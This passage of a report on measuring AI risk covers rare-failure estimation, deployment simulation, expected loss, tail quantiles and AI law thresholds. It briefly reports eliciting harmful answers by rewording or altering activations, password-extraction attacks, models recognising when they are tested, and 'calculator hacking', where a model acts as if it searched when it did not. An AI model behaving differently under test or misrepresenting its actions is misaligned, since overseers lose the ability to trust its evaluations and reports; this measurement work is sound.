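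Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. They create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as one thousandth of an answer. With this technique, called importance sampling, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method that doesn't need this access, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes more precise estimates that could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

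Better estimates for individual queries also showed how much the wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for a request that nobody has tried in any wording.

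### When test queries differ from real ones

A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of queries. Suppose the refund agent gives in to 2% of customers who ask for money they are not owed. If a quarter of the 100,000 refund requests are undeserved, the agent will grant 500 wrong refunds. If word spreads that the agent is generous and undeserved requests double to 50,000, it will grant 1,000, even though the agent has not changed. Testing can also overestimate the rate if the testers are more cunning than ordinary customers.

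Jones and colleagues used the same mix in their tests and deployments, and acknowledge that real attackers would adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a mismatch in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

One remedy is to test on real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the failures. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the failure rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments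 between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simulation's forecasts followed the real rates fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

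The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 100 million replies, the predicted rate would produce 1,700 cases and the real rate 35,200. Most of this error came from a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users. Without that difference, the largest error for the model would have been about 2.5-fold. Tests therefore have to match real use in their tools and settings as well as their queries.

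Models can often tell when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use and about 5% of those from simulated deployment. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's failure rate in tests will be the same in real use, although a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it.

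Williams and colleagues note that even a sample of a million realistic conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the formula for at least one harm, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

### When the failure rate and the amount of use change

The estimate of np failures also depends on the failure rate p staying constant, or on p being the average rate over all n uses. Suppose a faulty update makes a system fail ten times as often for one week of the year. With equal use each week, the expected annual total rises by about 17%, but a test in any other week would not detect the increase.

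Williams and colleagues found that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the models' instructions during the deployments, rather than from changes in what users asked. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the week of release may be wrong six months later.

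Use can also grow faster than safety improves. In November 2026, Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how far the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown. If use grew 4.6-fold as well, and developers halved the number of failures per use, the total number of failures would be

0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3

times as large. A system that caused 1,000 harms in the first year would cause 2,300 in the next, even though each use had become twice as safe. To stop the total from rising, developers would have to cut the failure rate by about 78%.

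But use may not grow in step with capacity, because chips can stand idle and companies can spend extra capacity on longer tasks instead of more of them. Idle chips may not be the main concern, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for the kind of work agents do. Still, the 4.6-fold figure only illustrates how exposure might grow. To estimate that growth, an analyst needs counts of conversations, transactions or tasks from the companies that run the systems.

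### Steps within one task

An AI agent may take many actions to complete one task, and each is an opportunity to do harm. If each step causes harm with probability h, independently of the others, the probability that a task of T steps includes at least one harmful step is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

Williams and colleagues report that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. If a task has 300 steps and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, about 3% of such tasks would include a harmful step. Keeping that share below 1% would require a rate per step of about one in 30,000.

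Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use this formula to estimate the risk from a single agent. They write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability of harm "super-linearly at small h", meaning that it more than doubles. In fact it always less than doubles. With one step, the probability is p. With two, it is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²,

which is slightly less than 2p because the chance that both steps cause harm would otherwise count twice. The same calculation works for a task of any length, with p as the probability of harm before the doubling. At h = 1%, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the probability from 9.6% to 18.2%, and going from 100 to 200 raises it from 63% to 87%.

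Longer tasks can be disproportionately risky if the chance of harm rises along the way, perhaps because the agent builds on its own earlier mistakes. Suppose the chance is 0.1% at the first step, 0.2% at the second, and so on. A 10-step task then has a 5.4% chance of harm and a 20-step task has a 19% chance, about three and a half times as much. The constant-h formula does not account for this increase, so a developer who has measured h only on short tasks should not use the formula to predict the risk of long ones.

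## Expected loss

Expected loss is the average of the loss distribution, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. If a system can cause losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

E[L] = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + …

For System B, the expected loss is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year, the same as System A's certain loss. The average doesn't show the difference between them, but averages are very easy to add up.

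### Why expected losses add

Suppose the retailer's refund agent loses L₁ in a year and its invoice agent loses L₂. List every way the year could turn out, and let p(ω) be the probability of outcome ω. The expected total is

Σ p(ω) [L₁(ω) + L₂(ω)] = Σ p(ω) L₁(ω) + Σ p(ω) L₂(ω) = E[L₁] + E[L₂].

The proof only rearranges a sum. It makes no assumption about whether the agents fail together, and repeating it covers any number of deployments. For example, suppose each agent has a 10% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing:

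| When the agents fail | Chance of losing $1 million in total | Chance of losing $2 million in total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 20% | 0% | $200,000 |
| Independently | 18% | 1% | $200,000 |
| Always in the same year | 0% | 10% | $200,000 |

An analyst can therefore estimate each deployment's expected loss separately and add the results. The chance of losing $2 million in a year, by contrast, depends on how the failures are related.

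### Budgets and thresholds

Because expected losses add, a regulator can set one limit for the total and let an operator decide how to stay within it. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, did this for rocket launches. It had allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. The new rule allowed 100 per million for all three combined. A launch with 60 per million from debris and 5 per million from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old rule but passed the new one, with a total of 70. The regulator doesn't need to know whether one explosion tends to cause both debris and toxic gas, as long as nobody counts the same casualty under two hazards. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still measures collective launch risk as an expected number of casualties.

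Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a similar budget for AI. They define AI risk as expected harm and divide it among a system's datasets, hardware and models. This is harder to justify because the proof is about adding losses, not attributing them to causes. If a loss occurs only when bad data is combined with a weak model, fixing either would prevent all of it, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Banerjee and Raju accept this and describe their split as a working allocation, not a claim about causation.

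A limit on expected loss can also apply to different dangers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company could set the same limit, in deaths or dollars, for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. These are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Without an estimate of harm, nobody can say whether a company's threshold for hacking is stricter than its threshold for biology.

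### Breaking expected loss into factors

Analysts rarely estimate an expected loss directly. For harm caused by an AI system's own failures, Srivastava multiplies three factors:

expected loss per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity, given that harm.

Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests under realistic use show how often the system fails. Testers have to force failures to measure how often the safeguards stop them. Estimating the size of the loss requires data on what the harm costs.

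An estimate of expected loss can be wrong if severity is averaged over all attempted errors instead of only those that get through. The refund agent attempts 500 wrong refunds a year, averaging $40. Suppose 400 of them are for $20 and 100 are for $120. The retailer now has staff approve any refund above $50, and they catch 90 of the large ones. The probability that a wrong refund gets through is now 410/500, or 82%. Multiplying the 410 refunds by the old average of $40 gives an annual loss of $16,400. But the refunds that get through average about $22.44, so the true loss is $9,200.

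This formula leaves out harm that occurs when nothing has failed. An agent that correctly applies a harsh refund policy can still hurt a customer, so Srivastava estimates such harm separately. Misuse also has its own formula. Over a year, the expected harm from one kind of attack is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. In one ransomware scenario, for example, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiplied 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks each, a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million per success to get $102 million a year. N is hard to pin down because attackers respond to the defences they meet. If a safeguard halves P, attackers may give up, or they may try twice as often.

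Multiplying best guesses can also give the wrong average. Suppose P is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and h is equally likely to be $1 million or $9 million. Multiplying their averages, 10% and $5 million, gives $500,000 per attempt. But if P and h are always both high or both low, perhaps because more capable attackers succeed more often and do more damage, the true average is $820,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) therefore recommends simulating the whole range of each input instead of multiplying single values. The simulation corrects the error only if it includes the correlation between the inputs.

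### A calculation for AI-enabled cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used N × P × h in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to express different companies' hacking thresholds in one unit, dollars of expected harm a year. They asked how much harm would follow if a company gave the public access to a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026).

They started with the harm from cybercrime today. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates this at about $500 billion a year: $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion lost by businesses and $100 billion spent on defence. The paper scales up a US survey of individuals and a UK survey of businesses to cover the world, then adds an estimate of security spending. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because these are hard to measure. Its 90%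 confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed. Ransomware against large companies, for example, starts at 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assumed that AI would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra ones would succeed:

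5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

Over all ten kinds, AI adds $67.9 billion a year.

They then multiplied this by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 if the company publishes the model's weights, which lets anyone copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the total is then $135.8 billion. If only vetted customers have access, the multiplier varies by class of attacker, from 0.001 for the least skilled to 0.09 for states, and the total falls to $0.32 billion.

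As a limit, they took $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law SB-53, although the law applies it to a single incident and not to a year's total. The largest multiplier that stays within the limit is

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%.

So safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. The figure is about 7% if the baseline is $100 billion and about 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

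Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | $500 billion a year | Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate |
| Division among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Anterola and colleagues' assumption, fitted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | Their assumption |
| Success rate of extra attempts | 0.1% to 60% | Their assumption, except the 60% |
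| Release multipliers | About 0 to 2 | Their assumption |

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for each phase of a similar attack, they got 8.4%. They list this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

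The finding that losses from public access exceed the $1 billion limit is robust, but largely because the limit is so low. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, a 0.2% rise in cybercrime is enough to add $1 billion, and the data are too poor to detect AI-driven increases directly. The finding also barely depends on the model's skill at complex attacks. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. They propose a model's first full completions of the simulated attack as the trigger for extra safeguards, but their justification does not rely on the dollar figures.

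The $67.9 billion estimate could be too high or too low. Anterola and colleagues did not account for AI that helps defenders. If defenders prevented 75% of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would be $30.7 billion. They also applied the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers at the three lower skill levels improved to the same rates, the total would be about $164 billion.

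### The case for using only the average

Someone who thinks that A and B really are equally bad could argue as follows:

1. Harms add up.
2. A dollar or a death counts the same in a catastrophe as it does alone.
3. The average can be estimated.
4. Therefore, we should rank ways of deploying AI by their expected loss.

If harms add up and each counts the same wherever it occurs, the badness of an outcome depends only on the total loss. Under standard decision theory, we should weight the badness of each outcome by its probability. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson gives the two usual reasons: people who do this can expect to do better in the long run, and the rule follows from plausible principles of rational preference. Economists call the resulting attitude risk neutrality. This approach is useful in practice only if somebody can estimate the expected loss.

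### Harms that make each other worse

The total harm from several failures is not always the sum of the harm each would cause alone. Suppose two hospitals use AI booking systems, and each can take the other's patients in an emergency. An outage at one hospital costs $1 million, but simultaneous outages cost $5 million together. If each hospital has a 10% chance of an outage, adding the separate estimates gives an expected loss of $200,000. The true figure is $230,000 if the outages are independent and $500,000 if they always coincide.

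The proof still holds, because the expected losses add if each hospital's loss includes the extra loss caused by the other's outage. But an analyst who studies each hospital alone will miss that extra loss, and estimating it requires knowing how often the systems fail together. The same problem arises with Kasirzadeh's accumulating damage, where each unrepaired incident increases the loss from the next. Expected losses are therefore easy to add only when the separate estimates already include such interactions.

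### Whether a death counts more in a catastrophe

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses three problems described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one will certainly kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would address the 200-million-death risk first because he considers losing 200 million people much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

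Some regulators give large accidents extra weight. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a probability of one in 100,000 a year. The limit is one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll grows tenfold, the permitted number of expected deaths falls by a factor of ten, whereas a risk-neutral regulator would keep it constant.

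Surveys mostly find that people prefer a risk of catastrophe to a surer loss with the same average number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the more catastrophic option, such as a gamble that might kill everyone or no one. Three found an aversion to catastrophe, and three were mixed. This is weak evidence about what a society should do, because the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the wording could reverse the answers. In one problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose the gamble when the options were stated as deaths, but 72% chose the sure result when the same options were stated as lives saved.

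A better defence of risk neutrality is that a catastrophe often causes further harm, which an analyst can include in the loss. Rheinberger and Treich recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's risk is the same whether they split up or fly together, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will be left grieving for the others. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because losing both at once would leave the country without its leaders. In these examples, whether clustering deaths is better or worse depends on the harm to the survivors. An analyst who counts that harm has less need to give extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe.

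The same method can break the tie between A and B. If B's $1 billion disaster would also bankrupt its operator and cause another $300 million of harm to staff, customers and suppliers, then B's expected loss rises from $10 million to $13 million.

### Irreversible ruin

The long-run argument for using averages assumes that the operator stays in business. Suppose System B brings $15 million of benefits a year, for an average net gain of $5 million after its expected loss of $10 million. Over a century, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%, and if a disaster puts the operator out of business, there will be no later gains to offset the loss.

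One reply is to include the value of what the ruin would destroy in the loss. If the disaster wipes out a business worth $600 million as well as causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $16 million a year, and B is no longer worth running. This works well enough for a company, because other people can estimate its value. There is no agreed figure for the collapse of a civilisation, so the result depends almost entirely on the value the analyst chooses.

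Some people will reject the conclusion even when the expected loss can be calculated. Stefánsson points out that, under the standard theory, no outcome is so bad that we should never risk it for a slight improvement. A small enough chance of the worst disaster would be worth accepting for, say, a 0.1% increase in the world's income. Srivastava's procedure rules out such trades for prohibited or irreversible harms, however small the expected loss.

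An absolute ban on risking ruin would rule out almost every deployment, since hardly any has exactly zero probability of contributing to a disaster. If avoiding ruin always comes first, a one-in-a-trillion difference in its probability outweighs any number of ordinary deaths. A more workable rule would set a limit on the probability of ruin and rank the options below that limit by expected loss. Expected loss would no longer be the only criterion, but it would still apply to losses from which people can recover.

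### When rare events dominate the average

The third premise, that the average can be estimated, is more plausible for some harms than others. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of experts who favoured classifying AI systems by expected harm. The experts thought this could work for cybersecurity, which has a record of past attacks, but they found the error bars unacceptably wide for some other risks. They noted that the severity of an AI system escaping human control is especially hard to estimate.

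The difficulty is worst when rare events make up much of the average. The Pareto distribution, a common model for losses of very unequal size, shows how much they can contribute. Suppose every incident costs at least $10,000, and the probability that it costs more than x is

(10,000 / x)^α.

The number α is the tail exponent. The smaller it is, the more often very large losses occur. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is $10,000 × α / (α − 1). The share of that average supplied by the most expensive fraction q of incidents is

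q^(1 − 1/α).

For the worst one in 1,000 incidents, q is 0.001:

| Tail exponent α | Average loss | Loss exceeded by one incident in 1,000 | Share of the average from incidents above that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | $316,000 | 3% |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | $5.3 million | 53% |

One-in-1,000 incidents contribute little to the average loss when the exponent is 2, but more than half of it when the exponent is 1.1. A record of 1,000 independent incidents has a 37% chance of containing none that large, and at an exponent of 1.1, the average of a record without one will typically be less than half the true average. Fitting a curve to the data helps only if the exponent is accurate, because lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the average from $110,000 to $210,000.

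When the exponent α is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. When α is exactly 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute about $23,000 to the average, as do losses between $100,000 and $1 million and every tenfold range above that, without limit. An average calculated from real data is still finite, but it tends to grow as more incidents are recorded instead of settling down. Expected loss also cannot rank two systems when it is infinite for both, even if one causes ten times as many incidents as the other. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot handle risks with such heavy tails.

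Real losses have a ceiling because only so much can be lost, so the average loss is finite. With an exponent of 1, this solves much of the problem, because the average changes little when the ceiling does. Raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 trillion per incident raises the average only from about $194,000 to $240,000. But with an exponent of 0.5, the same change raises the average from $200 million to $2 billion, so the average mostly reflects the analyst's choice of ceiling.

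For ordinary cybercrime, the average seems fairly safe from this problem. Lukosiute and colleagues note that yearly damages are in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the WannaCry worm of 2017 cost at most about $10 billion. The problem is more serious for future worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the most powerful kind of exploit, worms that destroy data would plausibly add an average of billions of dollars in damage a year. There might be no such attack in most years, so a company would learn very little about the forecast's accuracy by comparing it with a few years of losses.

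## Exceedance probabilities and tail quantiles

A decision-maker who doesn't want to rely on an average can ask how likely the loss is to pass a stated size. The *exceedance probability* at a threshold x is

P(L > x),

the probability that the aggregate loss L is greater than x. For the retailer's refund agent, it is 3% at a threshold of $1 million.

A *tail quantile* converts a probability into a loss. At level q, it is the smallest x for which

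P(L ≤ x) ≥ q.

People in finance call a loss quantile value at risk, or VaR. The refund agent's 95% quantile is about $20,000, because its loss is no larger than that in 97% of years. Its 99% quantile is about $2 million.

### One curve, read in two directions

An *exceedance curve* shows the size of a loss on the horizontal axis and the probability of exceeding it on the vertical axis. The 95% quantile is the loss at which the curve falls to 5%.

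System A's curve stays at 100% until $10 million and then drops to zero. System B's stays at 1% until $1 billion.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing more than $5 million | 100% | 1% |
| Probability of losing more than $50 million | 0% | 1% |
| 95% quantile | $10 million | $0 |
| 99.5% quantile | $10 million | $1 billion |

A has the larger loss quantile at the 95% level, but at 99.5% B's is a hundred times as large as A's. The ranking flips just above 99%, where a small error in B's estimated chance of disaster can also change the quantile greatly. B's 99% quantile is zero if that chance is 0.99%, but $1 billion if it is 1.01%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare AI failure precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

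When losses are never negative, the area under the exceedance curve is the expected loss, so A's and B's curves have the same area under them. Any two different curves with the same area must cross, so some thresholds will favour one system and some the other. If one curve never rises above the other, no choice of threshold or level can reverse the ranking.

Both metrics also ignore how far a loss goes past the threshold. If B's disaster cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, B's 95% quantile would still be zero and its chance of losing more than $50 million would still be 1%. An operator judged only on the 95% quantile could reduce it from $10 million to zero by replacing A with B.

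### Exceedance curves in insurance and industrial safety

Catastrophe insurers use the whole exceedance curve. A modeller might simulate 10,000 possible years of storms, add up the insured losses in each, and sort the totals. The loss that 100 of those years exceed is the "one-in-100-year loss", or the 99% quantile. The name is a little misleading, because the chance of exceeding that loss at least once in 30 independent years is 26%. The EU's Solvency II rules base insurers' capital requirements on a one-in-200-year loss, the 99.5% quantile.

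Insurers need more than one point on the curve to price a policy. Suppose B's operator can pay the first $200 million of a loss and wants cover for the next $300 million. The insurer's expected annual payout is the area under B's curve between $200 million and $500 million, which is 1% × $300 million, or $3 million.

Safety regulators use a similar graph, the *F-N curve*, for deaths from industrial accidents. It shows F, the expected number of accidents a year that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the graph and reject any installation whose curve rises above it. The Dutch nuclear limits form such a line, and they become a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a single point as a guide, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in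 5,000 years.

The effect of a limit of this kind depends on what counts as one installation. If 1,000 independent sites each had a one-in-5,000 annual chance of such an accident, every site would just meet the British limit, but the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 18%. For AI, somebody would have to decide whether the limit applied to one deployment, every deployment of one model, or the whole industry.

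### One large event or many small ones

F-N curves count accidents by size and do not add up the deaths in a year, so 500 accidents that kill one person each would not breach a limit on accidents that kill 50.

The same distinction applies to money. Let M be the largest single loss in a year and L the year's total. Since M can never be greater than L,

P(M > x) ≤ P(L > x).

Insurers call the curve for M the occurrence curve and the curve for L the aggregate curve. The two can differ greatly. Suppose A's $10 million consists of 250,000 wrong refunds of $40 each. A's annual total then has a 100% chance of exceeding $1 million, while a single refund has no chance of exceeding it. B's only possible loss comes from one event, so its chance of exceeding $1 million is 1% on both curves. A therefore looks worse than B if the $1 million threshold applies to the annual total, but B looks worse if it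 applies to each event.

An analyst also has to decide where one event ends and another begins. If 1,000 criminals use the same flaw in a payment agent and each steals $2 million, the losses might count as one event of $2 billion or as 1,000 events of $2 million each. Reinsurance contracts often treat all storm damage within a set period, such as 72 hours, as one event.

### The thresholds in California and New York law

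Two American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, set their thresholds per incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

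The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss.

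New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definition, including the single-incident condition and the exclusion of share prices. The current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the Act's original text. The legislation tracker LegiPlex records that the bill became law on 27 March 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

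Neither definition includes a probability. Both specify a size of harm and require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", whereas an F-N limit specifies a number of deaths and how often an accident that large may happen. Two companies could agree that a model has a one-in-10,000 annual chance of causing a billion-dollar incident and still disagree about whether that is legally a catastrophic risk.

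The thresholds apply to single incidents, so Anterola and colleagues' annual total of $67.9 billion for a publicly available model cannot show that the model crosses California's threshold. They acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. Most of their total comes from common crimes, none of which comes near $1 billion on its own.

The two figures also cover different harms. Anterola and colleagues' baseline includes spending on defence, while the California law counts only damage to or loss of property. Much of their total comes from criminals who use AI as a tool. A gang that directs an AI system through an attack is arguably providing meaningful human oversight. If so, the law's cyberattack clause would not apply even if the damage passed $1 billion.

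The expected number of incidents above $1 billion in a year must be smaller than the expected annual loss divided by $1 billion, because each one adds more than $1 billion to the year's total. Anterola and colleagues estimate an expected loss of $0.32 billion a year if only vetted customers have access to the model. If that figure is right and covers all the relevant property damage, AI would add fewer than one such incident every three years on average. For public access, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 67.9 incidents a year, which is too high to be useful, and the true number could be zero.

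### What 272 experts expected by 2030

When there are few past events to count, analysts can ask experts for exceedance probabilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.

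The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons development. For each, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments continued their existing practices and added no AI-specific safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It stayed above 5% for all 24.

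These results are less alarming than they sound if much of the estimated probability comes from the dollar threshold. Treating $100 billion in damage as equivalent to a million deaths implies $100,000 per death, while FMCSA puts the average cost of a fatal truck crash at $15.2 million. The dollar threshold is therefore much easier to reach. If the experts counted losses that built up over the whole period, $20 billion a year for five years would be enough, which is about 4% of what cybercrime already costs. Separate probabilities for a million deaths and for $100 billion in damage would be more informative.

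The figures are also averages across experts, which can hide sharp disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%. A reader would learn more from the spread of the answers, especially for a risk on which a few people hold extreme views.

The chance that at least one of the 18 risks becomes catastrophic depends on how they are related, so it can't be found by simply adding their probabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the sum would be 180%, which cannot be a probability. The actual chance would be 10% if all 18 always became catastrophic together, about 85% if they were independent, and 100% if they overlapped as little as possible.

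The sum, 1.8, is the expected number of risk categories with a catastrophic outcome. It is not the expected number of catastrophes, because one event can belong to several categories. For example, competition might lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use for a devastating cyberattack. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

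The probability that each risk alone causes more than $100 billion of damage does not determine how likely the total is to exceed that threshold. Two risks that each cause $60 billion of damage would exceed it together but not alone. To calculate the probability for the total, an analyst needs the whole distribution of damage for each risk and some account of how the damage from one risk depends on the damage from the others.

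### How quantiles can penalise diversification

Adding quantiles causes a different problem. Suppose two AI deployments are independent, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 in a year and otherwise loses nothing. Each has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% quantile is 0. For the pair, the probability of no loss is

0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%,

which is below 95%. The probability of losing no more than 100 is 99.84%, since both would have to fail to lose more. The pair's 95% quantile is therefore 100, although the separate quantiles add up to 0.

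A risk metric is *subadditive* if its value for a combined portfolio is never greater than the sum of its values for the parts. This example shows that tail quantiles are not subadditive, so they fail one of the conditions for what the finance literature calls a coherent risk measure.

The failure can reward a company for making a worse choice. Suppose the company could run both deployments on one AI system, so that they always fail together, or on two independent systems:

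| | One system | Two independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 8 | 8 |
| Probability of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Probability of losing 200 | 4% | 0.16% |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 100 |

Using two systems makes the worst outcome 25 times less likely without increasing expected loss. A manager who relied on the 95% quantile would still choose one system.

The same problem can arise when a regulator sets limits on individual companies. If 100 independent companies each have one such deployment, every company reports a 95% quantile of 0, but the expected total loss is 400 and the 95% quantile of the total is 700. A rule that capped each company's quantile at zero would approve all of them without usefully limiting the total.

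Choosing a higher level fixes the two-deployment example. At 99%, each deployment has a quantile of 100, and so does the pair. However, a higher level does not help if losses have a sufficiently heavy tail. Take two independent losses with the Pareto distribution from the discussion of expected loss, where a smaller tail exponent α means more very large losses. A very large total usually comes from one huge loss, so the chance that the pair exceeds a high threshold is about twice the chance for one loss alone. At high levels, this makes the pair's quantile about

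2^(1/α)

times the quantile of one loss. With an exponent of 2, the factor is 1.4, which is less than the 2 obtained by adding the separate quantiles, so diversification gets some credit. With an exponent of 0.5, the factor is 4, and the pair's quantile is twice the sum however high the level. Losses that follow a bell curve do not have this problem at levels above 50%, which partly explains why quantiles work better for everyday market movements than for catastrophes.

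### Better averages with a worse tail

AI can improve a company's average performance while making its worst quarters more costly. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay for a student risk prize at the University of Cambridge, simulates this for an organisation with 200 employees. In the simulation, AI helps employees make fewer mistakes in ordinary times, but they increasingly rely on the same advice and so make the same mistakes at the same time.

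Compared with no AI, average errors fell by 38%, but the 99% quantile of quarterly losses rose by 56% to 1,714 in the model's units, which implies about 1,100 without AI. Productivity rose by 54%, so a manager would have had little reason to look for problems. Hatmi also reports a 94% rise in the tail metric after adjusting for the extra work employees complete with AI.

The result depends on several assumptions:

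- In 8% of quarters, the AI becomes reliable on fewer tasks at the same moment that a crisis hits the organisation. Hatmi based this frequency on how often large IT projects fail catastrophically.
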